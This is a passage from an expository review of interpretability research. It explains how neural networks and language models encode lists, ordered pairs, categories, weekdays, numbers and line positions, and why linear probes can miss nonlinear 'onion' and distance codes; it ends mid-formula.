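The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The candidate $u_t$ depends on the new token and the old state, and $z_t$ contains one gate between 0 and 1 for each entry. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old entry and mixes in 10% of the candidate. A gate near 0 is closed and leaves the entry almost unchanged.

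Csordás and colleagues expected a directional code and first hypothesized that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that holds only the token in that position. They tested this by swapping parts of the state between two runs of the network. Suppose the network reads "A Q C" in one run and "P B R" in another. If a subspace holds the second token, copying its contents from the second run into the first should make the network output "A B C".

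The researchers froze the network and used distributed alignment search to look for subspaces that made such swaps work. This method learns a rotation of the state vector, and the researchers added a learned assignment of each rotated entry to at most one position. The network's own decoder then produced the output, so a successful swap shows that the network uses the subspace, which a probe can't show. The swaps worked every time in the 1,024-unit networks and never in the 64-unit ones.

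Their second hypothesis was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. After producing A, a network could find the stored pair that begins with A and output the other member. If A occurs twice, this lookup is ambiguous and the network would need another mechanism. Pair subspaces explained the 256-unit networks well and the 128-unit ones partly, but swaps still failed in the smallest networks.

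Csordás and colleagues tested whether these failures occurred because the search was too weak to find small subspaces. They trained a second set of networks without the feedback, giving them only a blank token at each output step. In the 64-unit networks, pair swaps worked 95% of the time, so the method can find linear subspaces in a state of that size when they exist.

### Gates that close gradually

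A third hypothesis came from the behavior of the gates. In the 1,024-unit network, gates close abruptly, and the gates for different entries of the state close at different points in the list. An entry whose gate closes after the third token keeps the value it had then, so each position in the list gets its own part of the state. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together.

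Suppose the gates close gradually, all taking the values 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 for three successive tokens, and the candidate is just the new token's vector. The first token enters at a scale of 0.9, and the later updates shrink it to about 0.81. The second token ends up at about 0.089 and the third at 0.009. The result is an onion representation, in which all three tokens share the same entries of the state and each is about a tenth the size of the one before it.

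To test the hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues edited the state to replace one token with another at position j:

$$h'=h+s_j\odot(E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_j=g\,\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b$$

E contains one learned vector for each token, and $s_j$ is the scale for position j. The lists g, γ, β and b are also learned, and each has one number per entry of the state. The exponential term matters most. If γ is 0.5, for example, this term halves from one position to the next.

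| Result, in % (mean of five runs) | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List repeated correctly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap of position subspaces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap of pair subspaces | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Position swaps are a harder test than the other two because they often replace several tokens at once. Pair swaps and onion edits each change only one token, so their success rates at 64 units (1% for pair swaps and 87% for onion edits) are a fairer comparison. The form of the scale also matters. The onion edit worked only 21% of the time when the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which rules out exponential decay.

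The onion edit also works in the largest networks, even though they store each position in a separate subspace. It can do so because $s_j$ contains a separate scale for every entry. If all entries shrink at the same rate, a token's vector points the same way at every position and only its size changes. If the rates differ, its direction changes too, and if they differ greatly, each position uses nearly its own set of entries. A successful onion edit therefore does not by itself identify an onion code. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that the onion edit works and the linear swaps fail.

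However, the edit worked only 41% of the time in the 64-unit networks without feedback, which store pairs in linear subspaces.

### Peeling off one token at a time

The earlier example with the tokens A, (1, 0), and B, (0, 1), extends to longer lists. Let three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list "A B A" becomes

$$(1,0)+(0,0.1)+(0.01,0)=(1.01,\,0.1)$$

The horizontal entry is larger, so the decoder outputs A. Subtracting A at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1). The vertical entry is now larger, so the decoder outputs B. Subtracting B at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), so the decoder outputs A again. The feedback makes this possible in a GRU by supplying the token the network has just produced, which it needs in order to subtract that token.

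The onion edit also works in this example. Adding 0.1 × (1, −1) changes the middle token from B to A and gives (1.11, 0), the code for "A A A".

Csordás and colleagues also built this mechanism into a toy model. The scale shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with each token, and its sign flips when the output begins, so that the model subtracts each output token as it is fed back in. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. At 0.4, they contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ..., or about 0.67 of the current token's scale. At 0.6, the sum could reach 1.5, and several copies of a later token could outweigh the current one. The model had to learn only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

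### Why the probes fail

In the example, the digits of the horizontal entry record the list, with 1 for A and 0 for B. "A B A" gives 1.01 and "B A A" gives 0.11. The vertical entry adds no information, because it is always 1.11 minus the horizontal one. All eight lists therefore lie on a single line, and a linear probe can only compute a linear function of the position on that line.

If the eight lists are equally common, the best linear estimate explains 99% of the variance of the first token, 1% of the second and 0.01% of the third. The third token alternates along the line, with B at 0, A at 0.01, B at 0.1, A at 0.11 and so on, so no single threshold gets it right for more than five of the eight lists.

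The linear probe fails here because the larger layers affect its output far more than the smaller ones. Any weight that responds to A in third position responds a hundred times as strongly to A in first position. The equal-means theorem doesn't explain this failure, since the class means differ. The horizontal entry averages 0.56 when the third token is A and 0.55 when it is B, so a trained linear probe beats a constant by a tiny margin.

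When a linear probe barely beats a constant prediction, the cause can be an onion code or interference between crowded directions. The class means differ in both cases, so comparing them doesn't distinguish the two. An onion code is recognisable because its largest layer is easy to read and each smaller layer is harder than the last.

A nonlinear probe doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the line in the example, an MLP probe for the third token must change its output seven times. With nine positions, a probe for the last token would have to change its output 511 times, and each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend. The real networks have more dimensions and 30 symbols, so this count doesn't apply to them exactly, but it suggests why a general-purpose probe does poorly on a code that a short loop can decode.

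Csordás and colleagues trained several decoders on the final state of their 64-unit networks. The linear and MLP probes predicted the whole list at once. Two others were new GRUs, one with feedback and one without. The onion probe repeatedly identified the dominant token and subtracted it at the learned scale for that position.

| Decoder trained on a 64-unit state, accuracy in % | Original network had feedback | Original network had no feedback |
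|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| MLP probe | 4 | 95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| New GRU with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |

The paper concludes that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation. The experiments support only the weaker claim that the decoders trained without feedback, including a standard MLP, didn't learn to do so. The onion probe takes only the state vector as input and generates its own feedback, so there is a nonlinear function that recovers the list from that vector.

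The classifier inside the onion probe also contains a LayerNorm. After several subtractions, the remaining vector is tiny, and LayerNorm can rescale it to a standard size before classification. The researchers found that the probe can work without LayerNorm but learns much faster with it.

### Why small networks use an onion code

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a network that gives every combination of token and position its own direction needs 270 directions, but the smallest networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions and a set of scales.

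This can't be the whole explanation, because 64-unit networks without feedback also stored up to nine tokens from 30 symbols, and they solved the task perfectly with a code that a linear probe could read 89% of the time. A 64-unit state therefore has enough room for a largely linear code. Feedback makes the onion code usable, and training then seems to produce it when the state is small. The shortage of room is more serious at 48 units, where only the networks with feedback still learned the task well.

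The onion code suits reading a list in order or in reverse, but a network that needs the seventh token first would have to remove six others. Numerical precision also limits how many tokens the code can hold. In the 16-bit format bf16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so an entry that holds 1 can't also register a change of 0.00066, the ninth scale in the toy model. The GRUs still learned onion codes easily in bf16. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries store redundant copies, which together preserve more detail than one entry could, but they did not measure the code's capacity.

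They tested only GRUs, and only on this task. They suspect that other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, benefit from the same code, and that transformers and state-space models (a newer family of recurrent architectures) could learn it too.

### Storing the order of two tokens

Keeping a list in order is one case of relational composition, combining feature vectors in a way that preserves how they relate to one another. Wattenberg and Viégas explain that a plain sum loses these relations. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

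One solution is additive matrix binding, which passes each vector through a different fixed matrix before adding:

$$r=Ax+By$$

For example, A might copy the first token's two-entry vector into the first half of a four-entry vector, and B might copy the second token's vector into the second half. The token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give (1, 0, 0, 1) in that order and (0, 1, 1, 0) in reverse. The two positions don't need separate entries, because random matrices also send a feature to two nearly perpendicular directions, one for each position. A linear probe can then read a feature in the first position by taking the inner product of r with $Av_i$, where $v_i$ is the feature's vector.

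This directional code uses two directions for every feature, and longer lists require even more. The extra directions make the readings interfere more with each other. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A method that searches activations for feature directions would list "toxic text" several times, once for each role, without showing that the entries are related.

They also describe a hypothetical case in which echoes mislead a probe. A transformer adds information about the previous token, passed through A, to each token's own vector. A probe trained only on a harmless final token would find the echo direction for toxicity, $Av$, and might predict toxic text accurately. But if the model's next word depends more on the current token's own toxicity direction, $v$, subtracting the echo would change little. The best direction for predicting a behaviour would then differ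 from the best one for controlling it, which they offer as a possible explanation for mismatches that other researchers had reported.

A ratio code avoids the duplicates. *Order by Scale* reports that a small transformer with attention layers and no feed-forward modules stored an ordered pair as a weighted sum of the two vectors. It might, for example, store 0.7x + 0.3y. In the formula above, A and B are then multiples of the identity matrix, so a token's vector has the same direction in either position and only its weight changes.

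Attention can easily produce such a sum. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, with weights that add up to 1, and passes them all through the same matrix. A head that attends more to the first token than to the second has already encoded their order. A 2026 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, fits this account. In a model trained to copy ordered pairs of tokens, one latent of a sparse autoencoder trained on the model closely followed the difference in attention between the two inputs.

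A linear probe can read part of this code. Suppose the token vectors are orthogonal, every pair contains two different tokens, and the weights are always 0.7 and 0.3. The projection on a token's direction is 0.7 if the token comes first, 0.3 if it comes second and 0 if it is absent. A threshold at 0.5 identifies the first token perfectly, but no single threshold isolates the second, because 0.3 lies between 0 and 0.7. With a large vocabulary, a linear probe trained to detect "this token comes second" would give its highest scores to pairs in which the token comes first. Its accuracy could still look good, because it would correctly reject the many pairs that don't contain the token.

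Ratio codes are also less flexible than matrix binding. Wattenberg and Viégas show how to store a tree by applying a matrix $M_1$ for each first child and a matrix $M_2$ for each second child. The second child of a first child then gets the product $M_1M_2$, and the first child of a second child gets $M_2M_1$. Matrix products generally depend on order, so the two nodes get different vectors. If the weights 0.7 and 0.3 replace the matrices, both nodes get a weight of 0.21, so the weights don't distinguish them.

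*Order by Scale* studies a deliberately constrained toy transformer and leaves finding the mechanism in a large language model to future work. Still, it shows that a magnitude code doesn't require a recurrent network with a small hidden state. It also casts doubt on the common practice of treating a feature as either present or absent, because the transformer represents both tokens in either order and only their magnitudes differ.

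### A classifier with two features on one axis

In 2026, BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, offered prizes for explaining an unusual text classifier in its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The classifier predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a country or contains a question. A fixed language model turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers, and a small trained network makes the predictions from that vector. After one hidden layer with 64 units, all but one of the features have their own direction. Entrants had to identify the exception and explain how the network encodes it.

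One entrant trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each feature. For seven features, both reached an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than chance, and the MLP probe scored 0.987.

The entrant first checked whether "country" was a combination of other features. If it had been the XOR of "food" and "person", for example, a nonlinear probe could have computed it from the directions that encode those two features. The entrant tested AND, OR and XOR on every pair of the other features, and none of the 63 combinations matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time.

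Assigning each point to the nearer of the two class centres also failed, with an accuracy of 49.5%. This method is another linear classifier, because its boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres, so it fails when the centres coincide. The result therefore provides little evidence about clusters.

Vector length did better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country had shorter activation vectors on average. That score is too high to be chance but leaves much of the feature unexplained, so the entrant tried a quadratic probe on the first eight principal components of the activations, which scored 0.973. Using only eight components limits memorisation, because the probe has 45 adjustable parameters instead of the 2,145 it would need for all 64 units.

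The matrix of a quadratic probe shows which sizes it uses. Any symmetric matrix breaks down into perpendicular axes $q_i$, its eigenvectors, each with a weight $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

$$x^\top Ax=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2$$

If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the rest, the probe mostly measures distance from zero along a single axis. In the puzzle, the largest eigenvalue by magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. Its negative sign means that the score for "country" falls as a text's position on that axis moves away from zero in either direction.

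This axis was close to the direction for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The entrant then projected the activations onto the food direction itself and squared the result.

| Test for "country" | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
| Whole-vector length (shorter means "country") | 0.79 |
| Strongest axis of the quadratic probe | 0.944 |
| Quadratic probe on eight components | 0.973 |
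| Squared projection on the food direction | 0.976 |
| MLP probe | 0.987 |

The network therefore stores two features on one axis. The sign of the projection gives "food", and its distance from zero gives "country". Suppose texts about food lie at 3 without a country and at 1 with one, while texts not about food lie at −3 without a country and at −1 with one. A distance below 2 then identifies a country. Food and country occurred independently in the data, so texts with and without a country both average roughly zero on this axis, and a linear probe cannot separate them. The length of the whole vector gave only a partial signal because it also depends on all the other axes.

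Another entrant found that a two-dimensional plane captured the code slightly better than a single axis. In that plane, direction carries "food" and "sentiment", while distance from the centre carries "country". To test whether the network uses the distance, the entrant moved texts without a country towards the centre, which changed the network's answer from "no country" to "country" in 82% of cases. Moving texts with a country outwards changed the answer from "country" to "no country" in 99%. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases. In the next layer, several ReLU units each respond to movement outwards in a different direction, and their sum approximates the distance, which makes "country" linearly readable again.

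### Whether BlueDot built the code in

What the puzzle shows about neural networks depends on how its network came to use this code, but BlueDot doesn't explain how it trained the network. It describes most other networks as linear, in contrast to its own, and asks entrants to train one with an even weirder representation.

The evidence suggests that this encoding was designed deliberately. Just before this layer's ReLU, a linear probe can still read "country" well. Almost all of that signal is in 53 of the 64 units, which receive negative inputs for nearly every text. The ReLU sets these inputs to zero, which erases the linear copy and leaves only the distance code. The entrant who found this suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe at this layer.

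A third entrant's baseline makes an accident even less likely. This network had the same general design, but it was trained only to predict the eight features, and three of its units were confined to a curved surface. A linear probe at the corresponding layer recovered "country" with an AUROC above 0.999, so ordinary training on this task can leave the feature linearly readable.

This doesn't prove how BlueDot trained its classifier, but it makes the puzzle poor evidence that networks develop such codes on their own. The puzzle is better evidence about methods, because it shows that a network can use a distance code accurately while a linear probe fails to detect it, and that a short series of tests can identify the axis involved. The GRUs are stronger evidence about what training produces, because Csordás and colleagues trained them only to repeat lists and found the onion code afterwards.

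### From small networks to large ones

The results from small GRUs don't show how common onion codes are in large networks, but the trend with size favours linear codes. A linear probe recovered 1% of lists from 64-unit networks and 99% from 1,024-unit ones. If only size mattered, an onion code would be of little use in large language models.

Csordás and colleagues argue that crowding may matter more than size. A language model has far more features than dimensions, so it may be under the same pressure to compress them as a small GRU. But their own networks without feedback were just as crowded at 64 units and still learned a mostly linear code, which weakens this argument. A nonlinear code probably requires both crowding and a way to read the layers in sequence.

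Transformers have less need to pack a list into one vector, because attention can read the separate vectors of earlier tokens. But they have the mechanisms that peeling requires. A language model feeds each token it produces back into its input, and one layer can subtract a component from the residual stream before the next layer uses it. RMSNorm would then enlarge what remained, much as LayerNorm does in the onion probe. It is unknown whether any trained transformer does this.

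The ratio code is a more natural candidate because every attention head computes weighted sums. Detecting it in a language model would require an intervention like the ones on the GRUs. A researcher would swap the magnitudes of two components without changing their directions, then check whether the model reverses the order of the items they represent.

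## How language models hold categories, numbers and positions

Nobody chooses which variables a language model learns from ordinary text, so researchers study properties they can label from the text itself, such as the kind of object a word names, the day of the week, the value of a number or the distance from the start of a line. Several groups have reached opposite conclusions about the same property in nearly the same models. They often measured different things: what a probe can read, how the activation vectors are spaced, or which edits change the model's output.

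### Categories as corners of a simplex

A single direction suits a variable with two opposite values, such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite, and "kind of animal" has many values. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the linear representation hypothesis to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In their account, the values of a category form a simplex, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four.

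A language model scores possible next words by inner products. If the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "horse" lay on a line, with "dog" exactly halfway, the score of "dog" would always be the average of the other two, so "dog" could never score highest. If the three vectors form a triangle, each word can score highest in some context. Park and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can assign every possible set of probabilities to k values, the vectors for those values form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that these vectors have a fixed length as well as a direction. Without a fixed length, each value would be a ray from the origin instead of a corner of the simplex.

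They also predict that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, so the differences between kinds of animal are at right angles to the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues checked these predictions in Google's Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The final version of the paper adds LLaMA-3. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same pattern for human languages. Three Germanic languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly orthogonal to the direction for the Germanic family. Similar languages are closer together, so the corners are not equally far apart.

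However, simplices are easy to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the same orthogonality and polytopes (many-cornered shapes) appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. This can happen because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, k unrelated vectors almost always form a simplex. One of them would lie in the flat space through the others only by coincidence. Unrelated vectors are also nearly orthogonal. If they have length 1 and a researcher uses their average as the "parent" concept, the parent's inner product with each of them is about 1/k. Its inner product with the difference between any two is therefore about zero, which is the predicted orthogonality. Arbitrary words would thus pass the tests for both simplices and orthogonality. The unequal distances between languages are more informative, since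 unrelated vectors would be about equally far apart.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) provides evidence for categories that doesn't depend on simplices. It tested whether language models group 1,112 everyday objects into 18 categories such as tools, clothing and furniture. The researchers left out one object at a time, averaged the vectors of the other objects in each category, and assigned the left-out object to the category with the closest average. The assignments were correct about 90% of the time. The researchers measured closeness by angle, so the category must be available from direction alone.

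A categorical code requires the space between groups to be meaningless, which accurate grouping alone doesn't show. That space may well be meaningless in networks trained to classify. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, a 2020 finding that each category's vectors converge on one corner of a simplex in the final layer. Later theory extends this finding to language models by treating next-word prediction as classification with uncertain labels. But when the labels are uncertain, a point between "cat" and "dog" could mean that either word might come next.

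### Days and months in a circle

Engels and colleagues found circles for both the weekdays and the months, and asked whether such a circle is a single feature or a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is not reducible, because its horizontal and vertical positions constrain each other and both are nonzero at most points.

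To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

The intervention began with the five principal components that best described the activations on the day token. A linear map from these components to two numbers placed day α (counted from 0 to 6) as close as possible to

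$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

To turn Monday into Thursday, the researchers moved the activation to Thursday's point on this circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. The averaging removed any other copy of the day that the model might have used. In early layers, the edit shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about Thursday. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

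Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating half a turn around a circle of months. The addition happens at the last token of the question, in layer 18, where probes find no circle of months or weekdays. Such a circle appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has the answer.

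Their evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across copies from months to addition, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month.

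The results of both sets of interventions can be right, because Engels and colleagues edited the day token, where the circle supplies one of the two quantities to be added, while Feucht and colleagues examined the place where the model adds them. They found that the sum has its own circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

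### A ring or seven clusters

Olah's test for a continuous code is whether times of day fall between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity in Mistral 7B. When they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its vector shifted towards the previous or next day.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activation vectors for the seven days of the week. When they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, the model's answer passed smoothly through the days in order. When they moved it along a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours.

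Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that this smoothness depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the output. When Gupta and colleagues instead moved along the curve in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes in layer 2 affect layer 28. The effect was weakest in seven regions, one around each day, which extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel. In earlier work, such weak effects were typical of activations that occur in normal use.

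They reproduced the shifts for times of day, but the shifts were small. Clock times turned a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. The model also didn't seem to use the shifts. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore has a separate direction for time of day.

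When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", vectors stayed near the spoke of one of the two days but moved towards the centre, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between spokes either. The average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller for prompts that gave both days equal weight than for prompts that specified one day. Angle therefore encodes the day, with something like confidence encoded in the distance from the centre.

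In natural text, the clusters are hard to see. Across 32,799 excerpts ending in a weekday, the vectors for each day scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the vectors formed seven distinct clusters.

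Some of the evidence for separate states is weaker. The scores of weekday words account for much of the sensitivity pattern, though a smaller version remains without them, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark normal activations. The results for time of day and natural text don't depend on that assumption, and they favour a categorical code whose clusters happen to lie in a circle. A variable such as colour, which varies continuously in the world, may not be encoded this way.

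A linear probe can read part of this code. If the seven clusters are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday projects to 1 on its own direction and the nearest other days project to 0.62, so a threshold between those values identifies Monday. A linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 does worse, explaining at most 66% of the variance, because it can't reproduce the jump from 7 back to 1. Months cause the same difficulty. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh found a correlation of only 0.41 between a month's place in the calendar and its position on a principal component, compared with about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9.

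### The value of a number

Researchers disagree about whether a model stores a number's overall value or its separate digits. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) support the first view in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation vector at the number's last token. On synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", a probe on Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, the error was about 19%.

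These probes depend heavily on their training data. One trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. A probe trained on both explained over 99.8%, so there is a direction that works for both notations, but training on only one doesn't find it.

Language models can encode which of two numbers is larger and still answer wrongly when asked. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers written in different notations. The models were right 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and two of them almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. A linear classifier on the activations at the end of the same question was right 93 to 99% of the time. When both numbers were in the same notation,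 the models compared them perfectly.

The probes also had an advantage over the models because they trained on many labelled examples, while the models saw one. After fine-tuning on the task, the models averaged 92%. The average rose to 95% when fine-tuning also trained them to make the comparison easier for a linear classifier to read. That suggests better internal representations help, but the researchers didn't edit activations to test which representations the models use.

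*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers and the answer is 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. A model that stored only an approximate total should make errors close to the right answer.

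They therefore trained a probe for each digit position that maps the activation vector linearly to a point in the plane and reads the digit from the point's angle, as on a clock face marked with ten digits. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole value recovered the exact number less than 1% of the time.

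Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3. Moving the tens digit this way should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in 47 to 50%. An edit along a linear direction for value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches means the model may also hold other copies of the number.

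A vector can hold both an approximate value and exact digits, and studies of the two use different standards of success. An error of 2.3% on 375 is about 9, which is small for an estimate of value but too large to identify the last digit. Digit circles could also inflate the score of a probe for value. If the digits of the numbers from 0 to 999 lie evenly on three separate circles, a linear probe can reach a correlation of 0.80 with the value, even though no direction is dedicated to value. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for a direction that encodes value, though an R² above 0.99 is harder to explain by digit circles.

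### Fitting 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) examined how models space numbers. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Logarithmic spacing would produce this effect, since it puts 1 and 2 as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each in five different sentences, and averaged each number's vectors across the sentences.

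A linear probe trained to predict the logarithm from these vectors achieved an R² of 1.0 in every layer. This is not evidence that the vectors encode the logarithm, because the probe has 4,096 weights, one for each vector entry, and only 26 values to fit, so it can fit any labels. Three vectors in two dimensions show the same effect. For (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with the labels 5, 2 and 9, the weights (7, 4) and the constant −2 give a perfect fit. If we shuffle the labels to 9, 5 and 2, the weights (−3, −7) and the constant 12 fit just as well. A linear function with a constant term can take any values at the corners of a simplex, and 26 unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are the corners of one.

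Probes can fail on numbers they were not trained on. Singh trained probes on nine of the ten digits and tested them on the tenth. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, R² fell below zero, meaning the probes did worse than always guessing the average. Singh attributes the drop mainly to the digit 0, which lies far from the others.

Cacioli's main evidence avoids the probe. It uses the distances between all 325 pairs of numbers and compares two formulas:

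$$d=a+b\,|n_1-n_2|\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=a+b\,|\log n_1-\log n_2|$$

Each formula has only two adjustable constants, so neither can fit arbitrary data. In the layers of Llama where the pattern was clearest, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88% of the variance in distances and the linear one 14 to 32%. The logarithmic formula fit better in all 16 of the later layers of both models. It also fit better whether Cacioli measured distance in the usual way or by angle, so the spacing doesn't depend on vector length. Randomly reassigning the numbers to the vectors almost never produced as good a match.

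The result supports compressed spacing, but not necessarily a logarithm along one direction, since other smooth compressive curves would give similar distances. The study also doesn't test how a model distinguishes 371 from 372, because every number above 10 in the set except 15 ends in zero. Differences in the number of digits explained only 8 to 15% of the variance in the distances, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm.

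To find out whether the models use this spacing, Cacioli shifted activations along the direction the probe found and compared each shift with shifts along ten random directions. The probe's perfect fit didn't validate its direction, so Cacioli first checked that the leading principal component, which doesn't depend on labels, correlated above 0.80 with the logarithm.

The planned test used pairs of ordinary numerals, but the models were already right at least 97% of the time, which left little room for an effect. Cacioli then switched to harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, shifting activations along the probe's direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random shifts did. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only about 1.2 times that of a random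 shift. A clear pattern in the vectors therefore does not guarantee that the model uses it for comparison. But the test moved activations along a single line, so later layers could still use a number's value in some nonlinear way. The probe that supplied the direction could also have fitted perfectly in many other ways.

### Position in a line of text

In the line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model has to compute the character count because its input contains tokens instead of characters. It then compares the count with the width of the text to determine whether the next word fits.

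A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters. The model represents counts along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance along it. The probe succeeds because some projection of this curve rises almost steadily with the count, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model encodes the count in a single direction.

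Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve in two ways. The first treats it as ten discrete features, which are entries in a learned dictionary. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely. The second description treats the curve as a continuous variable, with the vector moving steadily along it as the line gets longer. The ten features mark points on the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features represent the positions between them, with slight kinks near the marked points.

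Interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. When the researchers removed it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For a line with 42 characters, they also subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

These edits don't distinguish between the two descriptions, because the ten features and the curve occupy the same subspace. But the evidence for a continuous variable is stronger here than for weekdays. Counts between 45 and 55 occur regularly in text, and their vectors lie on the curve between the vectors for 45 and 55, whereas no comparable intermediate values have been found between Tuesday and Wednesday.

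The curve also makes computation easier. An attention head compares vectors by inner products. If count c and line width w each lay along a single direction, the inner product would be proportional to c × w, which keeps growing when the count passes the width. On a circle, where each has an angle, the inner product is

$$\cos(\theta_c-\theta_w)$$

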